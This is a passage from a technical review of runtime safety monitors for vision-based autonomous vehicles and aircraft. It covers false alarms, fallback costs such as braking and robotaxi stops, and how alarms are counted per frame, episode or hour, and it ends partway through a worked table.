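They used these percentages in a Markov model, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the aircraft's true state, looks up the controller's command for that estimate, and moves the aircraft accordingly. Software then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure within a given number of steps.

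The researchers compared this system with one that had a runtime guard, which looks for patterns in the network's activations that tend to accompany errors above 1 metre or 5 degrees. When the guard rejects an image, the camera takes another, and after a set number of rejections in a row the system hands control to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot. The guard accepted 9,125 of the images, or 82.1%. The researchers rebuilt the confusion matrices from only these images and reran the model.

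They plotted the failure probabilities without listing the values. Calculating them from the model code in the extended version of the paper gives approximately:

| Event | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within 3 steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 steps | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far within 29 steps | 26% | 13% |
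| Hands over control (aborts) | – | about 0.0001% |

The guard roughly halves the failures over three steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider short runs the relevant case because the system only steers between one planned waypoint and the next. The guard rejects 18% of images but almost never triggers the fallback, because a rejection normally only delays the system while it takes another image.

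The tiny abort probability depends on the model treating every new image as an independent draw, which seems unrealistic. If the system allowed ten attempts, the chance that all ten images would be rejected would be 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million. But images taken a moment apart in the same fog tend to be rejected together. In the extreme case, where one rejection meant that all the others would follow, the chance of an abort would be 17.9% at every step. The network's errors probably persist too, since a skid mark that causes an error in one frame is likely to cause one in the next.

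The researchers also assume that the mix of images in operation matches that in the dataset, and they describe the result as an average-case analysis. They calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the computation was too slow beyond four steps. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* proposes models that use ranges of probabilities, partly to avoid relying on a single known distribution.

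### A monitor derived from the closed loop

TaxiNet's guard checks for errors of a certain size, whether or not they endanger the aircraft. In the companion paper *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead derive a monitor from the safety requirement. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion, let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and compute which sequences of estimates are certain to keep the aircraft safe. The monitor aborts the run as soon as the estimates depart from all of these sequences.

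Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. If the network reports that the aircraft is too far left, the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up right of the line and heading right. Now only an estimate that makes the controller turn left is safe, and the monitor aborts if the network gives any other.

With this monitor the model never fails, but the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The paper gives probabilities for a version with only three position bands. At the first step, the network's estimate causes a right turn 29.4% of the time, and from there 25.7% of estimates would lead to failure. Multiplying these gives a 7.6% chance of an abort after a right turn. The rarer path to the left adds 0.1%, so the monitor aborts 7.7% of runs within two steps. Continuing the calculation gives about 49% within ten steps and 88% within 30. The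 wide bands probably exaggerate these figures, because any further movement outwards from an outer band counts as leaving the taxiway. A more accurate network also slows the rise.

In her slides for the 2023 talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu describes this monitor as safe but liable to prevent the system from operating. In this model, however, the monitor raises no false alarms. Each command has a fixed effect, so the monitor can work out the aircraft's true position from the commands alone, and it aborts only when the next command would cause a failure. The probability of an abort therefore equals the probability that the unmonitored aircraft would have failed.

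In this case, the three scores don't show that about half the runs end early. If a failed run counts as 1 unit of hazard and the mission return is the number of steps completed, then after ten steps the monitor has a safety gain of 0.49, no residual hazard and no availability cost, since every run it aborts would have ended at the same step without it. Availability cost measures only the mission return lost relative to the unmonitored system, so a team also needs to report the share of runs completed. On a real aircraft, wind and uneven braking would make the position less certain, and a monitor of this kind would have to abort some safe runs too.

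### Monitoring for hazards instead of errors

Two recent studies try to detect dangerous cases directly on systems more like cars. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that raises an alarm in conditions where a car detector tends to fail. It uses fuzzy rules, which group driving conditions by their similarity to typical examples, such as a clear city street at night. They scored the monitor first on any missed object and then only on hazardous misses, defined as missed cars in the region directly ahead. They compared it with several other monitors, including a neural network and random alarms.

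| Target and monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any miss: fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Any miss: neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Any miss: random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Hazardous miss: fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Hazardous miss: neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Hazardous miss: random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

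The fuzzy monitor's safety gain of zero means that it detected none of the hazardous misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been as safe without reducing availability. The scores therefore don't support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the fuzzy monitor can guard against hazardous misses with little loss of availability. They reply in part that they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector is unreliable, which left little to gain. But some hazard remained, and the neural network detected about 85% of it, though only by rejecting about 77% of the harmless images.

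The comparison is rough in any case. Safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same for every monitor tested on the same detector and images, but when any miss counts, the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. There are only about a dozen hazardous misses. The team also used stored images and the simplified returns, so no alarm affected any driving. In their own safety analysis, the car's tracking software loses a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash requires five more. Many of the misses they label hazardous would therefore be harmless in closed loop.

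In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) predict safety violations instead of perception errors. They motivate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing the gravity or the pole's mass and length often produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller kept the pole upright, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have raised false alarms.

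One monitor predicts a vehicle's path over the next five steps and finds the smallest distance to any obstacle. It subtracts the minimum safe distance and a margin for prediction error, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. During operation, each time it overestimates the distance by more than the margin, it adjusts towards a wider margin. Each time the margin is sufficient, it adjusts towards a narrower one by a ninth as much. Over a long run, the margin is therefore too small about 10% of the time, even in unfamiliar conditions. The monitor also trains extra predictors on situations it predicted badly.

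| Test | Method | Violations detected | Precision | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five laser-sensor rays missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Race car, five other vehicles | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With margin and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full method detects nearly all the violations, but in the race-car test 41% of its alarms are false. Ignoring harmless errors doesn't eliminate false alarms, because the monitor still has to allow for an uncertain future. Lin and colleagues also give their monitor the exact positions of the vehicle and the obstacles. If a vehicle relies on a camera for these positions, its monitor would need another source, or it would be subject to the same errors it should guard against.

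The alarms were scored on simulated runs that continued to a collision or a time limit, with no fallback. This is a sound way to label violations, because the alarms couldn't prevent the events they predicted. But testing whether a five-step warning is long enough would require rerunning the same scenarios with the fallback connected.

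## What does an unnecessary fallback cost?

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the fallback it triggers. A car that slows slightly for a shadow loses less than a second, while one that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Availability cost covers only lost mission performance, so a team also has to ask what new danger each fallback brings and whether the machine can carry it out when the alarm comes.

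### The main fallbacks

| Fallback | What a needless one loses | New danger | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Seconds | Traffic behind closes in | Some room behind |
| Emergency braking | Speed and comfort | Rear-end collision, injured passengers | Tyre grip and a gap behind |
| Stopping in lane | Minutes, also for others | Collision, blocked ambulances | A place where standing still is safe |
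| Pulling over | Minutes | A lane change during a possible perception fault | A free kerb or shoulder, and a way to find it |
| Going around (aircraft) | Fuel and a landing slot | A climb back into traffic and a second approach | Engine power, fuel and a clear climb path |
| Calling a remote operator | Waiting time and the operator's attention | Standing in traffic meanwhile, wrong advice | A data link and a free operator |
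| Handing over to the driver | The driver's attention | A late or clumsy takeover | An alert driver and several seconds |

The conditions that set off an alarm often make the fallback harder. Heavy rain degrades camera images and lengthens braking distances. A car whose camera is obscured may need that camera to find the hard shoulder. Sinha and colleagues' taxiing aircraft avoids the problem because its fallback doesn't need the camera and its software accepts a manoeuvre only if a safe braking plan exists.

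A fallback that depends on other people needs a second fallback. According to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, if one of Aurora's driverless trucks asks a remote specialist for help and nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway.

Designers can also put milder responses first. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose a car that first ignores whichever perception network disagrees with the others, then switches to simple geometric detection by laser scanner, and only then stops or calls an operator. They tested the monitors on a Volkswagen in a car park but did not test the switch to simpler perception. In one test, a box on the road had a poster of a car on it. The camera network reported a truck, the laser network reported no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. The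 stop was hardly unnecessary, because the monitor had found a real perception error and the box was an obstacle.

### Why cancelling matters

Letting the machine cancel a fallback limits the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a car brakes on a motorway and the car behind brakes identically 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. If the front car brakes from 30 metres per second to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 45 metres. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared but cancels after one second, it loses 8 metres per second and the gap shrinks by 12 metres. Cars that start 30 metres apart would therefore collide in the first case but still have 18 metres between them in the second.

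Cancelling a fallback also saves driving time, as in the pedestrian-braking example. The drone's parachute can't be cancelled once it opens, so the flight ends even if the alarm turns out to be false.

### Unexpected braking in production cars

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several car makers over cars that brake with no obstacle ahead. The largest set of reports concerns Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, none involving a crash. Typically, a car on cruise control at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. By the rule above, such a slowdown shortens the gap to the car behind by about 7 to 13 metres, which most following drivers can handle.

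NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said this didn't rule out a defect. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both suggest that the problem lay in the driving system's own perception, and the record doesn't identify a separate monitor as the cause.

Honda's cases involve automatic emergency braking, which detects a coming collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. It works much like a monitor with a fallback, except that it monitors a person. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of needless activation in CR-V and Accord cars, 31 of which alleged a crash. Reports from all sources totaled 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The investigation covered nearly 3 million cars, according to Newsday (2024). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency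 Braking* (2025) describes a second investigation, which covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, with 475 reports and three alleged crashes.

Honda told the regulator that some customers may have misunderstood the system's limits. In July 2026, however, *Product Update* (Blank, 2026) told Honda's dealers that software programming issues could make certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs decelerate unexpectedly, and announced an update to the braking software. Of the braking cases, this is the closest to an admitted fault in a component that triggers a fallback.

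About 2.4% of the CR-V and Accord complaints allege a crash, while none of the Tesla reports do. Harder braking is a plausible reason for the difference, but the figures can't establish it, because people are more likely to complain after a crash than after a scare. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody counted the needless activations that drivers didn't report.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles after two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). In one of them, according to Zoox, its vehicle braked harder than necessary as another vehicle approached quickly from behind and moved across the lane. NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision". The fallback therefore helped cause the kind of collision it was meant to prevent. The fault lay in how the driving software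 predicted collisions, but it is unclear from the public documents whether a separate monitor made that prediction.

### Robotaxis stopped in traffic

Stopping avoids the danger of hard braking but can obstruct other road users. City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported growing interference with fire and medical crews. The best-documented case came on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

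Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But Waymo (2026) reports, in a filing to California's utilities regulator, that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 pm that day and that answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

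The filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews retrieved it. The total overstates the effect of the remote checks because it includes stops with ordinary causes such as congestion.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

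The documented failure was in the fallback, which made every car wait for the same group of operators. The public record doesn't show that a monitor misread the scene, and Waymo maintains that its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases. The requests were correct alarms if the target condition is a dark signal, but most were probably false alarms if it is a junction that the car can't cross safely. Waymo hasn't published how many requests its operators approved.

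The case also raises the question of whether stopping in a live lane should count as a fallback. A driverless car that can't continue should reach a safe state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard definition needs a minimum requirement, so that a stop in the middle of a junction wouldn't automatically qualify.

### From alarms per hour to operators

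A short calculation shows how a fleet that copes easily on ordinary days can come to a standstill. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars, about 4 million miles of driving a week and roughly 70 remote agents on duty at any time. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, that is about 38,000 vehicle-hours a day, or about 1,600 cars on the road at once.

Suppose each car stops to ask for help once every two hours, independently of the others, and each answer takes one minute. These figures are invented because Waymo doesn't publish its own.

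- stops per day = 0.5 × 38,000 = 19,000
- requests per hour = 0.5 × 1,600 = 800
- operators busy on average = 800 × 1/60 ≈ 13

With 70 operators on duty, almost no car waits. Random variation hardly matters either, since the number of busy operators would rarely exceed 25.

Now suppose a power cut affects 600 of the cars, and each needs an answer after every four minutes of driving. The other 1,000 cars keep about eight operators busy, which leaves roughly 60 for the blackout. If nobody had to wait, each affected car would drive for four minutes and spend one minute getting an answer, so the 600 cars would make 120 requests a minute. That is twice what 60 operators can answer.

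A stationary car doesn't reach another junction, so the queue grows only until waiting has slowed requests to the rate at which operators answer them. At 60 answers a minute, each of the 600 cars gets one every ten minutes. It spends four of those minutes driving, one with an operator and five in the queue, so 360 cars are standing still at any moment.

Five hours of this would add 18,000 stops, about 0.3% of the roughly 7 million in an ordinary year. That would barely change the fleet's annual average, so a company that tracked only alarms per vehicle-hour could overlook its worst day.

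Even if all 7,000 crossings during the blackout had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have occupied only about 20 operators if spread evenly over six hours. The requests must have bunched together or taken much longer to answer, or fewer operators must have been free than the later figure of 70 suggests. Waymo describes a concentrated spike, which fits the first explanation.

The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. In the example, if cars asked once every 16 minutes of driving instead of every four, demand would fall to about 35 requests a minute and the queue would disappear. However, humans would make fewer checks at the junctions where a car might be wrong.

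Empty batteries, like power cuts, can strand many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. A perception alarm didn't cause that problem, but a fleet that has to clear many stranded cars faces the same shortage of people.

### What frequent false alarms do to people

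People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The Tesla drivers' habit of pressing the accelerator made needless braking much less dangerous, but it could also cancel a justified slowdown. The habit becomes more reasonable as a larger share of the braking is needless.

Remote operators face a similar temptation to approve requests without looking. If only one request in 1,000 involves a real danger, an operator who does this is right 99.9% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether an operator would catch the dangerous request. A company could test this by mixing recorded hazards into the queue and counting how many the operators approve.

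Outsiders can't estimate how strong this temptation is for robotaxi operators. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven declined to say. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The account doesn't link the mistake to alarm fatigue, but it shows that a human check can turn a cautious stop into a dangerous manoeuvre.

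### When many false alarms are acceptable

Frequent false alarms do little harm if each one triggers a response that is safe, reversible and takes little time or effort. For instance, when the TaxiNet guard rejected an image, the system usually took another.

Slowing down can disrupt a trip almost as little. A car that drops from 15 to 13 metres per second for five seconds falls 10 metres behind, a delay of about 0.7 seconds. A two-minute stop delays it as much as 180 such slowdowns. At the lower speed, the car needs about 10.6 metres to stop instead of 14.1, a quarter less. A monitor could therefore slow the car on weak evidence and stop it only if the evidence grows stronger, provided that the slowdowns are too gentle to surprise the traffic behind.

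A false alarm does even less harm when it only saves a recording for engineers, and this use suits monitors that are too slow for anything else. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that interprets video and text to judge whether a car's action fits the scene, for example whether it braked for a stop sign printed on a billboard. On 235 computer-generated clips, the paper's two-stage method had 25 misses and 15 false alarms, while a simpler method had 51 misses and 9 false alarms. For an engineer reviewing recordings, 26 fewer misses are well worth six more false alarms. The method is currently too slow for emergency braking, since one version took a median of 47 seconds per clip, in which time a car moving at 13 metres per second travels about 600 metres.

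## Should alarms be counted by frame, by episode or by hour?

The harm from false alarms depends on how many separate fallbacks they trigger. For a monitor that triggers a fallback, the most useful measures are the number of separate false alarms per hour of operation and the share of hazardous episodes without a timely alarm. Test results often give only the share of camera frames with an alarm, which can be badly misleading about both.

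### From alarm frames to separate alarms

At 10 frames a second, a monitor scores 36,000 frames an hour. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame therefore gives 36 alarm frames an hour.

Suppose first that the frames are independent and that each has a probability p of a false alarm. The chance that n frames all pass without an alarm is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

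With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45% in one minute of driving (600 frames) and 99.8% in a ten-minute trip (6,000 frames). To keep the chance per trip to 1%, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one frame in 600,000.

In practice, neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. If low sun triggers an alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next few, and the machine brakes once for the whole cluster. The table keeps the per-frame alarm rate at 0.1% and varies only the size of the clusters, assuming they start at random times.

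| Alarm frames per cluster | Separate alarms per hour | Ten-minute trips with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 99.8% |
| 12 (1.2 seconds) | 3 | 39% |
| 360 (36 seconds) | 0.1 | 1.7% |

The same false-alarm rate per frame could mean a needless stop on almost every trip or on one trip in 60, depending on how the alarms cluster. Clustering also means that a test provides less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

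### Hazardous frames and hazardous episodes

A high detection rate per frame can also hide the fact that a monitor always alarms too late. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's distance error exceeds its limit 3 seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway, and the recording continues for 7 seconds after the departure. Every frame from the violation onwards counts as hazardous. The monitor's alarm starts 2 seconds before the departure and stays on, so it covers 90 of the 100 hazardous frames. But at 5 metres per second the aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it must start braking 2.5 seconds before it would leave the runway, half a second before the alarm starts.

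If every run goes like this, the monitor detects 90% of hazardous frames but prevents no departures. Another monitor might flag only the first frame of each violation, which is 1% of the hazardous frames, and prevent every departure.

### Counting rules

A team should fix its counting rules before it looks at the results, because each rule can change the score.

Alarms close together should count as one. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated alerts about the same situation as a single detection when evaluating a monitor that checks whether pilots and controllers keep to radio procedures. In three busy hours at one airport, human annotators found 12 violations. The best version of the monitor had a recall of 92% and a precision of 79%, which corresponds to 11 detections and three false alarms,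 or one false alarm an hour. Without merging, the counts would have depended on how often the surveillance data arrived. For a vehicle, it is natural to merge alarms that occur within the time the fallback takes, since an alarm during a stop that has already begun triggers nothing new.

A timely alarm falls within a window that closes when the lead time reaches zero. The window also needs an opening time, or a stray alarm much earlier in the run would count as a detection. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for social rules of the road, such as stopping for a school bus, that uses a small classifier trained on the judgments of a vision-language model. The monitor detected 99.8% of hazardous events, and its first alarm came on average 2.5 seconds before the labeled onset.

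The researchers set no limit on how early an alarm could come. In the construction-zone clips, the first alarm came an average of 3.3 seconds before the hazard. Each clip lasts 10 seconds, and about 38% of the frames are safe. If the safe frames all precede the hazard, the hazard began about 3.8 seconds into the clip on average, and the first alarm came about half a second in. A monitor that raised an alarm in the first frame of every clip would have had perfect recall and an even longer lead.

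The event a team measures the lead from also matters, because a long lead before one event doesn't guarantee that the fallback has time to work. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, built a monitor that checks whether a car's planned manoeuvre fits the apparent intentions of other road users. In a replay of a real crash, the alarm came 68 milliseconds after the car began to drift but 166 milliseconds before it left its corridor. The corrected plan kept the car inside in all ten replays. Xu and Sankar had decided in advance that the alarm must come before the drift, so they recorded the case as a failure. In three of four other crash clips, the alarm came 0.8 to 1.4 seconds before the drift, but the car was already at the edge of the corridor and the correction couldn't keep it inside.

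An alarm can also fall in the right window by chance. The first version of Xu and Sankar's monitor detected one of these crashes 0.1 seconds before the drift, but only because of the same scoring fault that caused its false alarms. That version raised about 25 alarms a minute on ordinary highway recordings. If alarms came at random at that rate, a three-second window would contain at least one 72% of the time. A detection rate means little without comparison to this chance level.

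Alarms raised after the fallback has started usually shouldn't count. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) counts at most one alarm per recording, because the first might cause a response, after which later ones would have no effect. If the machine can resume, the team should re-arm the monitor once the fallback ends and exclude the time spent stopped from the operating hours.

An episode with no hazard counts as a false positive if it contains any alarm and as a true negative otherwise, as in the tests of RAPT, a monitor for humanoid robots. In a hazardous episode, an alarm before the window opens is a false alarm, and the episode still counts as a miss if the alarm comes only after the window closes.

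### Voting and hysteresis

Designers often make a monitor wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. A k-of-n vote, for example, raises an alarm only when at least k of the last n frames exceed the threshold. If frames are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance that a given 3-of-5 vote raises a false alarm is about 10 × 0.001³, or 1 in 100 million. At 36,000 votes an hour, that is at most about one false alarm in 2,800 hours.

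Correlation between frames removes most of this benefit. If the false positives come in clusters of 12 frames, a 3-of-5 vote lets every cluster through, and the monitor still raises three false alarms an hour. Voting therefore works well against isolated glitches but poorly against conditions that last many frames, such as low sun.

Voting also adds delay. Even if every frame exceeds the threshold once the hazard begins, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 13 metres per second travels 2.6 metres in that time. A 30-of-50 vote would reject the 12-frame clusters but add at least 2.9 seconds, or 38 metres of travel.

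Hysteresis uses two thresholds. The alarm starts when the score rises above the higher one and ends only when the score falls below the lower one. With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it would switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. Hysteresis joins these short alarms into a single long alarm. If the starting threshold stays the same, hysteresis doesn't delay the alarm, but it can increase the number of alarm frames and never reduces it. In Xu and Sankar's test on ordinary urban driving, hysteresis left the number of false alarms at two and raised the share of time in alarm from 0.3% to 1.4%.

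LSRE had the opposite result. Over 30 minutes of ordinary driving in the CARLA simulator, its hysteresis filter cut false alarms from about 1,490 to 176 of 18,000 frames (8.29% to 0.98%). Since hysteresis alone can't remove alarm frames, the filtered version must also have a stricter threshold for starting an alarm, which could delay some alarms and cause misses. The classifier detected 94% of hazardous frames in familiar scene types, but Cheng and colleagues measured this without smoothing, so it may not hold for the filtered version.

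The paper concludes that the filter eliminates nearly all false triggers, but it doesn't report the number of separate alarms. The remaining 176 false-trigger frames could be 18 alarms of about a second each, which is 36 an hour, or two alarms of about nine seconds each, which is four an hour.

### Alarms per minute and mean time to false alarm

Counting separate alarms per minute or hour avoids the problem of clusters, but the result still depends on the data and on how often the monitor makes a decision. Xu and Sankar report both kinds of difference:

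| Recordings of ordinary driving | Length | Decisions per second | False alarms | Per minute | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 5.9 minutes | 2 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.28% |
| Highway | 8.0 minutes | 10 | 60 | 7.5 | 1.25% |

The highway alarm rate is 22 times the urban one per minute but only about four times per decision. The monitor also smooths its score by giving each new value a weight of 30%, so the score takes five times as long to reflect a sudden jump at two decisions a second as at ten. Xu and Sankar therefore call the comparison between the two rates indicative.

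The rest of the difference may come from the lane-finding software rather than from highways as such. The software relies on a yellow centre line, which the highway recordings lack, and it found the lane in only 4.5% of frames. The urban rate is also very uncertain, since it rests on two false alarms in six minutes. Both rates were higher in the first version, at 1.5 and 25.4 a minute, because it treated an "uncertain" answer from its language model as half a conflict. The second version treats that answer as an abstention.

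The mean time to false alarm is the average time until the first false alarm in hazard-free operation. If false alarms come at random at a constant rate, it is the reciprocal of the hourly rate, so three false alarms an hour give a mean time of 20 minutes.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) pairs this measure with the worst-case average detection delay, the average time from a change to the alarm when the change comes at the least favourable moment. The paper's monitor tracks errors in a car's predictions of where other vehicles will go. It compares each block of 50 errors with the normal pattern, subtracts a small allowance from the difference and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

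As the threshold rises, the guaranteed mean time to false alarm grows exponentially, while the limit on the delay grows only linearly. In tests on three sets of real driving data with small artificial shifts, the monitor's delay was 15–35% shorter than that of the best earlier method of this type, at a similar mean time to false alarm. Use on the road adds a further delay, because the software can't fully score a three-second prediction until three seconds have passed.

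### Failure prediction in the Udacity simulator

Several studies use the same task, in which a neural network steers a car around a track in the Udacity simulator and fails if the car leaves the road. SelfOracle, a monitor from 2020, uses an autoencoder to flag unfamiliar camera images. ThirdEye instead uses attention maps, which mark the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reported that the monitor predicted 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead.

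*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both with ensembles. An ensemble is a set of driving networks trained from different random starting points, and the monitor's score is how much their steering angles disagree.

The thresholds come from normal driving alone, so the method needs no examples of failures. The researchers divide the normal runs into short windows, keep the highest score in each, and fit a gamma distribution to these scores. They then set the threshold so that a chosen share of normal windows, such as 1%, would exceed it under the fitted distribution.

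The test set contains 265 failures, some caused by severe weather or darkness, some by milder weather, and some by deliberate faults in the driving network. For each failure, the researchers check for an alarm one, two and three seconds beforehand. They consider three seconds enough time to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour. They ignore all frames after the car has left the road. The table averages the results over the three types of failure.

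| Monitor | Intended share of normal windows with an alarm | Failures predicted 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.1% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.1% | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

The ensembles did best overall. At three seconds they predicted slightly more failures than ThirdEye, with far fewer false alarms. Grewal and colleagues also replaced a fixed window of 15 frames with one based on each recording's frame rate, which they note changed the scores of the two older monitors. Part of the gap between ThirdEye's original 98% and the figures here may therefore come from the counting rule.

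The intended false-alarm rates look worse when expressed per hour. With one-second windows, 5% means 180 alarm windows an hour, 1% means 36 and 0.1% means 3.6. Even the ensembles could stop a car several times an hour if those windows didn't cluster. The study's normal driving consists of only one simulation for each type of failure, which isn't enough to show whether they would cluster. The researchers also chose the best threshold setting for each monitor after seeing the results, which probably makes all the monitors look better than they are.

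### Scoring whole recordings

Ayerdi and colleagues used a longer unit, the whole recording, in tests on a small rover that follows a track marked with tape. Their most sensitive monitor mirrors each camera image and checks whether the network's steering angle reverses, since a large mismatch suggests that the network is unreliable. The alarm threshold is 10% above the highest mismatch score in seven normal laps. Each recording counts once. It is a hit or a miss if the rover left the track, and a false alarm or a true negative if the lap was normal.

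The mirror check detected every recording in which a faulty network drove off the track. On the two circuits, it detected 35% and 65% of the recordings in which the researchers had added effects such as blur or artificial fog to the camera image. It raised no false alarms on the first circuit and three on the second, which the paper gives as a rate of 10%. But a lap of the second circuit takes about 24 seconds, so three false alarms in 35 laps, or 14 minutes of driving, amount to about 13 an hour.

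Recording length affects the detection rates too. The faulty networks drove for an average of 40 seconds on one circuit and 20 on the other before leaving the track, while the disturbed images led to a departure within about seven seconds on the first circuit and five on the second. The monitors therefore had much more time to detect the faulty networks. When alarms had to come one or two seconds before the departure, all the monitors scored much lower on the disturbed images. On the faulty networks, the mirror check and its variants did almost as well even when alarms had to come four seconds before.

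The choice of hazard-free episodes matters just as much. The recordings also include laps with milder problems, in which the rover stayed on the track. The mirror check raised an alarm in 50% and 8% of laps with mildly disturbed images on the two circuits, and in 53% and 23% of laps with mildly faulty networks. If the target condition is leaving the track, these are all false alarms, and a test on normal laps alone would have missed most of them.

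For the Udacity simulator, Ayerdi and colleagues counted each departure from the road separately, because one recording can contain several. The best version of SelfOracle detected every departure caused by weather or darkness. On the rover, the same design detected only about 10% of recordings with disturbed images. The counting rules differ, but a gap this large suggests that a monitor's results on one machine are a poor guide to its results on another.

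### One alarm log scored three ways

Suppose a team records 12 ten-minute taxi runs at 10 frames a second, with the fallback disconnected. In four runs, the distance error exceeds its limit 5 seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway. The recording continues for 5 seconds after the departure, so each of these four runs has 100 hazardous frames. An alarm is timely if it starts after the error exceeds its limit and at least 2.5 seconds before the departure. Alarms less than 5 seconds apart count as one, and the team assumes that the aircraft would continue taxiing after a needless stop.

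| Runs | Alarm frames | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 without a hazard | 12 in a row, then 6 in a row two seconds later | 1 false alarm |
| 1 without a hazard | 3 single frames, minutes apart | 3 false alarms |
| 6 without a hazard | None | – |
| 1 with a hazard | All frames from 4.5 seconds before the departure | 1 timely alarm |
| 2 with a hazard | All frames from 2 seconds before in one, 1.5 in the other | 2 misses |
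| 1 with a hazard | 9 in a row three minutes before the departure, then all frames from 1 second before | 1 false alarm, 1 miss |

The same log gives very different rates:

| Unit | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
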